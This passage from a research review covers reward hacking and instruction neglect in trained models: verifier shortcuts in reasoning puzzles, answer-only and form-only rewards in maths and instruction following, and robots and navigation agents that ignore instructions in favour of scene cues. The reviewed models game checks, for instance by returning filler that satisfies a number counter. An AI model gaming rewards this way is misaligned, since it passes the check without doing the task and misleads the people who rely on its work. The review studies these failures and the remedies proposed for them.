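The models in the comparison group also differ in how much they write. The GPT-4 models wrote at most 0.4 million tokens (pieces of words) over the whole benchmark, compared with 13.1 million for GPT-5 mini at high effort. Raising GPT-5 mini's effort, with no change in training, increased its shortcuts from 0 to 32 and then 83, so a model that reasons briefly may never reach the shortcut. Long reasoning alone is not enough, because the two OLMo-3 models wrote 16 to 18 million tokens without listing the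 trains.

OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B are the most closely matched of the finished models, with the same set-up but more reinforcement learning for OLMo-3.1. The count rose from 0 to 13 between them, which is too large a rise to attribute to chance but still only 1.3 percent of the puzzles. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have superseded them.

### The same model trained with each check

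Helff and colleagues tested the cause directly by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on these puzzles for about 500 steps. The usual verifier rewarded one copy, and the renamed check rewarded the other. The maximum reward was 10.

In the run with the usual verifier, the scores under the two checks rose together until about step 250. The usual score then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end the two were about 3.5 points apart. In the other run, the difference stayed near zero.

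This is much stronger evidence about the reward's effect than the comparison of finished models. The released OLMo-3 7B never listed the trains, yet a model of the same family and size learned to do so within a few hundred steps once the reward allowed it. Listing the trains also works on every puzzle, like the word "Certainly" in the arithmetic experiments, so each success reinforces the same habit. However, there was only one run per verifier, and the 3.5-point acceptance gap was measured during training. Helff and colleagues do not report a reward gap on unseen puzzles.

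### Rewarding only the answer

Many prompts combine a problem with an instruction about form, such as "use no commas" or "answer in Chinese". A reward that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a correct answer that ignores the instruction. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied whether training with such rewards makes models follow these instructions less often.

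Their benchmark, MathIF, consists of 420 maths problems, each with one to three instructions about form that a program can check. The best of 23 reasoning models followed all the instructions on only 50.7 percent of the problems. Fu and colleagues then trained four smaller models with GRPO, rewarding correct answers. The table gives the percentage of MathIF problems on which each model followed every instruction, and its average accuracy on separate maths benchmarks.

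| Model | Instructions followed, before | After | Maths accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 10.5 | 13.6 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 8.3 | 18.9 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 7.9 | 20.7 | 32.6 |

All four models followed fewer instructions afterwards, but three of them dropped by only two to eight problems, which could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 67 problems to 44, which is harder to attribute to chance. The models followed few instructions to begin with, so their scores could not have fallen much.

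Even the larger fall is weak evidence of a shortcut. The training data were ordinary maths problems without added instructions about form, so the models were never rewarded for disobeying such instructions. They may have become worse at following instructions because training didn't exercise the skill. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, which uses no reward, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score even further, to 7.9 percent.

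Allowing longer responses during training can also make a model worse at following instructions. Fu and colleagues trained another model further with the same kind of answer-only reward but different limits on response length. Before this training, the model followed all the instructions on 17.1 percent of problems. This rose to 19.1 percent with a limit of about 1,000 tokens and fell to 14.3 percent with a limit of about 8,000. Maths accuracy, initially 36.1 percent, fell to 28.7 percent with the shorter limit and rose to 39.8 percent with the longer one. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that reasoning step by step can make a model worse at following instructions even when its training is unchanged.

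One explanation is that long reasoning separates the instruction from the answer. When Fu and colleagues repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning, the share of problems on which Qwen3-32B followed all the instructions rose from 43.8 to 59.3 percent, but the model's accuracy fell from 70.0 to 63.8 percent. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that many reasoning models follow an instruction in their main response but break it in their reasoning.

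A cleaner test would put instructions about form into the training prompts and compare a reward for the answer alone with a reward for both. Several studies have trained models with rewards for following such instructions, and accuracy has held up fairly well:

- *Rufus-Air* (2026) added a stage of training on instructions to a model that had already had reinforcement learning on code. Its score on IFBench, a test of checkable instructions, rose from 63.8 to 77.8 percent. Its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, fell from 87.6 to 86.4, which is less than one problem.
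- In *SciIF* (2026), which covers scientific problems, training raised compliance with single instructions from 5.0 to 11.7 percent and correct answers from 24.3 to 25.7 percent.
- *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) trained a very small model on maths problems with added instructions. With its reasoning mode off, the paper's method gave the highest share of MathIF responses that were both correct and fully compliant, at 21.4 percent. A competing method had the highest maths accuracy, at 31.4 percent, so the two aims still pulled apart somewhat.

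### Rewarding only the form

The opposite reward, which checks the form of an answer and ignores the request, has done more damage. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three language-model judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request an average of 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This satisfied the program that counts numbers but scored 2.00 for quality.

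Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations with GRPO on 95,373 prompts, rewarding them for the share of the form requirements they met. On IFBench, average compliance rose from 27.0 to 44.9 percent. Average answer quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96, and quality fell in all five configurations. The training prompts contained the part of the instruction that the reward ignored, so this experiment fits the definition of an underspecified reward better than the maths experiment does.

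Their remedy, CALIF, uses the original model to estimate whether a response still addresses the request. It hides the form requirements and averages the log-probabilities that the original model assigns to the response's tokens. The lower limit is the log-probability of the original model's own response to the full prompt, and the upper limit is that of its own response to the request alone.

- Below the lower limit, the response earns the ordinary reward for form.
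- Between the limits, it earns an extra 0.1 if it meets at least one requirement.
- Above the upper limit, it earns nothing.

The upper limit is necessary because rewarding high probability without one led to a new shortcut, in which the model repeated predictable phrases.

With CALIF, average quality was 4.59, slightly above its starting value, and compliance rose to 34.6 percent, a gain less than half as large as with the ordinary reward. Some of the ordinary reward's extra compliance therefore came from responses that answered the request badly, though CALIF may also have discouraged some good ones. On prompts where the original model failed the form check and the trained model passed, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and 2.05 without it.

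Yoon and colleagues also compared three pairs of published OLMo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later model complied more but gave worse answers. Those models had also trained on other tasks, so the comparison agrees with the controlled experiment but cannot establish the cause by itself.

### Robots that carry out the usual task

Tests of robots have produced larger failures. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Most of the models below learned by copying recorded demonstrations, so their failures show what happens when the training data let a robot ignore the instruction, and are not evidence about rewards.

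LIBERO, a common benchmark, simulates a robot arm that moves household objects. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) reworded the benchmark's instructions and found that the success rate of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, fell only from 97.1 to 81.5 percent. Their other tests suggest that the model was largely ignoring the instructions. When they removed the instruction altogether, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped nearly to zero.

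Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from this idea, called LIBERO-CF, in *When Vision Overrides Language*. It keeps the familiar scenes but gives 50 new instructions that the robot could carry out there. They recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether it touched the object from the scene's original task. A robot can touch both in one trial. All figures are percentages.

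| Model | Success, original instruction | Success, no instruction | Touched requested object, new instruction | Touched original object, new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 4.7 | 83.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 28.8 | 63.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 30.8 | 65.6 |

To test whether robots failed new tasks because they lacked the skill to pick up the new object, Fang and colleagues removed the original object from one set of scenes and repeated the same instructions. Averaged over the three models, the share of trials in which the gripper touched the requested object rose from 39.0 to 64.4 percent, and the success rate rose from 20 to 40 percent. The original object had therefore been drawing the robots away from tasks they could sometimes do, although they still failed most of the time without it.

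Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on four models in *Encoded but Not in Control*. When asked for a different object, the models still went for the original one in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of simulated trials. The two models tested on a real arm did so in 80.8 and 94.2 percent of trials. A simple classifier could accurately identify the newly requested object from the models' internal activity, so the new instructions did reach the network, but they rarely determined which object the arm went to.

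### Why training allows the instruction to be ignored

In many robot datasets, each scene goes with one task. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the consequence as an inequality. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action:

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the information that the instruction adds about the action once the robot has seen the scene. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene. If the scene always reveals the task, the right side is zero and the instruction adds no information about the action.

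*APT* (2026) derives that the best policy that sees only the image has a training loss at most H(ℓ | v) higher than the best policy that also reads the instruction. If each scene has one instruction 99 percent of the time and another 1 percent, H(ℓ | v), the conditional entropy of the instruction given the image, is 0.056 (using natural logarithms). The paper argues that training then favours the simpler policy, which ignores the instruction. The agent that always goes to the most prominent object loses little reward for the same reason.

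Lian and colleagues confirmed the argument by training a model with no text at all. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, it succeeded 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.8 percent for the same design trained with text. The results on LIBERO depend on what the instruction adds:

| LIBERO tasks | Trained with text | Trained without text |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
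| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

In the Goal tasks, the same scene is used for ten goals, and the model without text succeeded about as often as it would have by guessing among them. The model trained with text scored 97.4 percent on these tasks, so the same design learns to use instructions when the training data make them necessary.

A third experiment is harder to interpret. Lian and colleagues trained models on varied recordings of real robots and tested them in a simulator, where the model without text almost never succeeded. They attribute this to reliance on visual cues that the simulator lacks. But the model without text may also have fitted its training data worse. Its training loss was 0.13, over 60 percent higher than the 0.08 of the model with text, though they describe the two losses as comparable.

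### When strange text lowers the score

Removing an instruction can lower a model's score both by taking away information and by giving the model an input unlike anything in its training. When Fang and colleagues removed the text at test time, π0.5 succeeded only 56.6 percent of the time in the LIBERO Object tasks. The model that Lian and colleagues trained without text reached 99.6 percent on the same tasks, so the scene contains enough information to do them. The two models differ in design, but much of π0.5's fall probably comes from the unfamiliar blank instruction.

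*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) found the same effect with unreadable instructions. The Spatial tasks all have the same goal, so the text is redundant, but unreadable text still reduced success to 61–64 percent for OpenVLA-OFT and 76–79 percent for π0.5.

Jiang and colleagues compared two kinds of bad instruction, neither of which reliably names the right object. One kept the original sentence but replaced its objects with random nouns, and the other was an unrelated sentence. On the Object tasks, π0.5 succeeded 98.2 percent of the time with the original instruction, 96.6 percent with random nouns and 64.9 percent with unrelated sentences. The much larger drop with unrelated sentences suggests that the model needs an instruction that looks like a normal command, even when it makes little use of the object's name.

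A drop in success after removing or scrambling the text can overstate how well a robot follows instructions, because the unfamiliar input may itself cause failures. A high score on this kind of test can also mislead. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". With the paper's remedy for unreliable language, π0 still completed 96.2 percent of the Object tasks but only 5.4 percent of the Goal tasks. The remedy made the robot robust to a useless instruction, which is a different skill from following a useful one. Swapping in a normal instruction for another feasible task avoids both problems, because the style of the text stays familiar while the correct behaviour changes.

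### Words that trigger old movements

A robot can respond to an instruction and still misunderstand it. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robots had to pick one of two objects, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The instruction identified the correct object by position or colour, and the test scenes recombined positions and colours that the models had seen in training.

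GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly in all trials with position words but in only 5 percent of those with colour words. A model that ignored the text would score about 50 percent on average, so the 5 percent score means that colour words had a strong effect in the wrong direction. In training, "red" had accompanied a downward movement, and the model still moved down when the red object was at the top. Another model, Being-H0.5, scored 95 percent for "red", when the red object was at the top, but only 45 percent for "blue" and 30 percent for "bottom". It tended to take the upper object regardless of the instruction. An average over all the instructions would have hidden both patterns.

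The same study found a similar failure with the order of steps. Robots learned to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. When told to pack fries and then a drink, they tended to start with the burger.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, used two changes to separate models' reliance on the scene from their reliance on the text. In one, taken from the benchmark *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five of six models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object used to be. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

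In the other test, the scene stayed the same but the instruction asked for a different object. Three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to the location of the scene's original task, so they were following the scene. The other three, all from the π family, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training. The text did control where these models went, but they used it to recall a place instead of identifying the object in the image.

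This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 went for the scene's original object 86.5 percent of the time. Both results could be right if that object sometimes stands where the requested object stood in training, because going for the original object and going to the trained position then lead to the same grasp. The habit a test appears to find may therefore depend on the scenes chosen.

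Zhang and colleagues traced the fault in π0.5 by blocking two routes through which the instruction affects the arm's movements inside the network. The instruction can affect them directly, or indirectly by changing how the network processes the image. Under a count that excluded ambiguous grasps, the unmodified model reached moved objects in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the indirect route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the conflict between the two routes.

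### Navigation at a fork

In Room-for-Room, removing the text showed how much an agent's route depended on having an instruction at all. In *NAVBIND*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) test whether newer navigation models respond correctly to a particular instruction. They took 1,648 pairs of recorded routes that share a stretch and then split. Each pair gave up to two test cases, one for each route's history before the fork, for a total of 3,252. In each case, they kept the agent's position and history the same and gave it two instructions that differed only in the remaining route.

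The table gives each model's published success rate on an earlier benchmark, how often its next four actions were identical under both instructions, and the factor by which the correct actions became more probable under the matching instruction. A factor of 1 means no effect. The factors are converted from the paper's average log-probability differences.

| Model | Published success | Identical actions | Increase in probability of correct actions |
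|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 85.8% | × 1.01 |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 32.4% | × 2.31 |
| FutureNav | 54.5% | 25.5% | × 1.55 |
| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 30.8% | × 1.44 |

Uni-NaVid has the highest success rate but barely responds to changed instructions. FutureNav changes its actions more often than StreamVLN does, but the new actions favour the instructed route less strongly. Counting changed actions would therefore rank the models differently from measuring whether the changes were right.

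Sun and colleagues acknowledge that joining parts of two instructions can produce unnatural text. StreamVLN predicted the correct actions less well from joined instructions than from original ones, and the drop was about twice as large for routes in its training data as for routes in unseen buildings. Awkward wording should affect both sets of routes about equally, so the extra drop suggests that the model had partly memorised which instructions went with which routes. The test also covers only four actions, so it cannot show whether an agent that takes the wrong branch later turns back.

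### Making robots use the instruction

The most direct remedy is to add demonstrations that distinguish the tasks. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of the usual task in each scene and zero, one or two of each alternative. They tested it on four alternative tasks, with ten trials each. It succeeded in 3 of the 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 with one of each and 22 with two. As with the coin and the cheese, a few cases that distinguished the tasks had a large effect, though these demonstrations also taught the robot the movements it needed.

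Other remedies change how a finished model chooses actions. Fang and colleagues run the model with the instruction and run a second version without it, then exaggerate the difference:

action = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₁ is the action with the instruction, a₀ is the action without it, and ω sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the instruction moves the arm's target 2 centimetres to the left of where the scene alone would send it. With ω = 1.5, the value used for π0.5, the shift becomes 3 centimetres. Using a separately trained image-only model for a₀ raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8 to 46.3 percent, and its success rate from 13.2 to 21.7 percent. Increasing ω shifted behaviour further towards the instruction but eventually made the movements less accurate.

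Fang and colleagues trained a version of π0.5 with the instruction randomly missing from some examples, so that one model could supply actions both with and without an instruction. On one group of tasks, the rate of touching the requested object fell from 39.3 to 9.5 percent, probably because the examples without instructions gave the model more practice at relying on the scene.

LangForce instead changes the training objective by adding a term that favours internal action representations from which the model can recover the instruction. This raised the success rate on four simulated tasks from 55.2 to 66.5 percent.

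These methods may not help when the instruction itself triggers the wrong movement, because strengthening the instruction's influence can also strengthen the error. Zhang and colleagues therefore amplify the route through the image and suppress the direct route. This raised π0.5's success rate with moved objects from 16.6 to 40.8 percent without further training.

### Robots trained by reinforcement learning

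There is much less evidence about instruction following in robots trained with rewards. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on the model OpenVLA. The robot had to put an object into a container. Training used 16 kinds of table and 16 kinds of object, and varied the positions.

Reinforcement learning moderately improved results on what Liu and colleagues call semantic tests. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later described this improvement as substantial, but Liu and colleagues use that word only for tests of changed positions and movements. The semantic tests include new wording, scenes where the robot must pick one of two objects, and unfamiliar objects and containers. A better score could therefore come from better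 vision, better handling or closer attention to the text. The comparison also changes the whole training method, so it cannot isolate the effect of a stricter or looser reward.

High scores on standard tasks do not always show that a robot is using its instructions. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to raise OpenVLA-OFT's average success on LIBERO from 42.1 to 98.1 percent. The model reached 98.3 percent on the Goal tasks, which requires using the text. But on the Object and Spatial tasks, a robot can earn nearly all the reward by doing what the scene suggests, as the model trained by imitation without text did.

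Fei and colleagues included one model trained with reinforcement learning, RIPT-VLA, in their tests of reworded instructions. Its success rate fell from 97.5 to 80.1 percent, a slightly larger drop than OpenVLA-OFT's. This does not suggest that reinforcement learning made the robot attend more closely to the text, but a robot that ignored the text could also do well on this test, because rewording leaves the task the same.

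As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested the same robot policy before and after reinforcement learning by changing the instructions in familiar scenes. Separating the effect of the reward from that of the scenes would also require two training runs in the same scenes, one rewarding completion of each scene's usual task and the other rewarding only the requested task.
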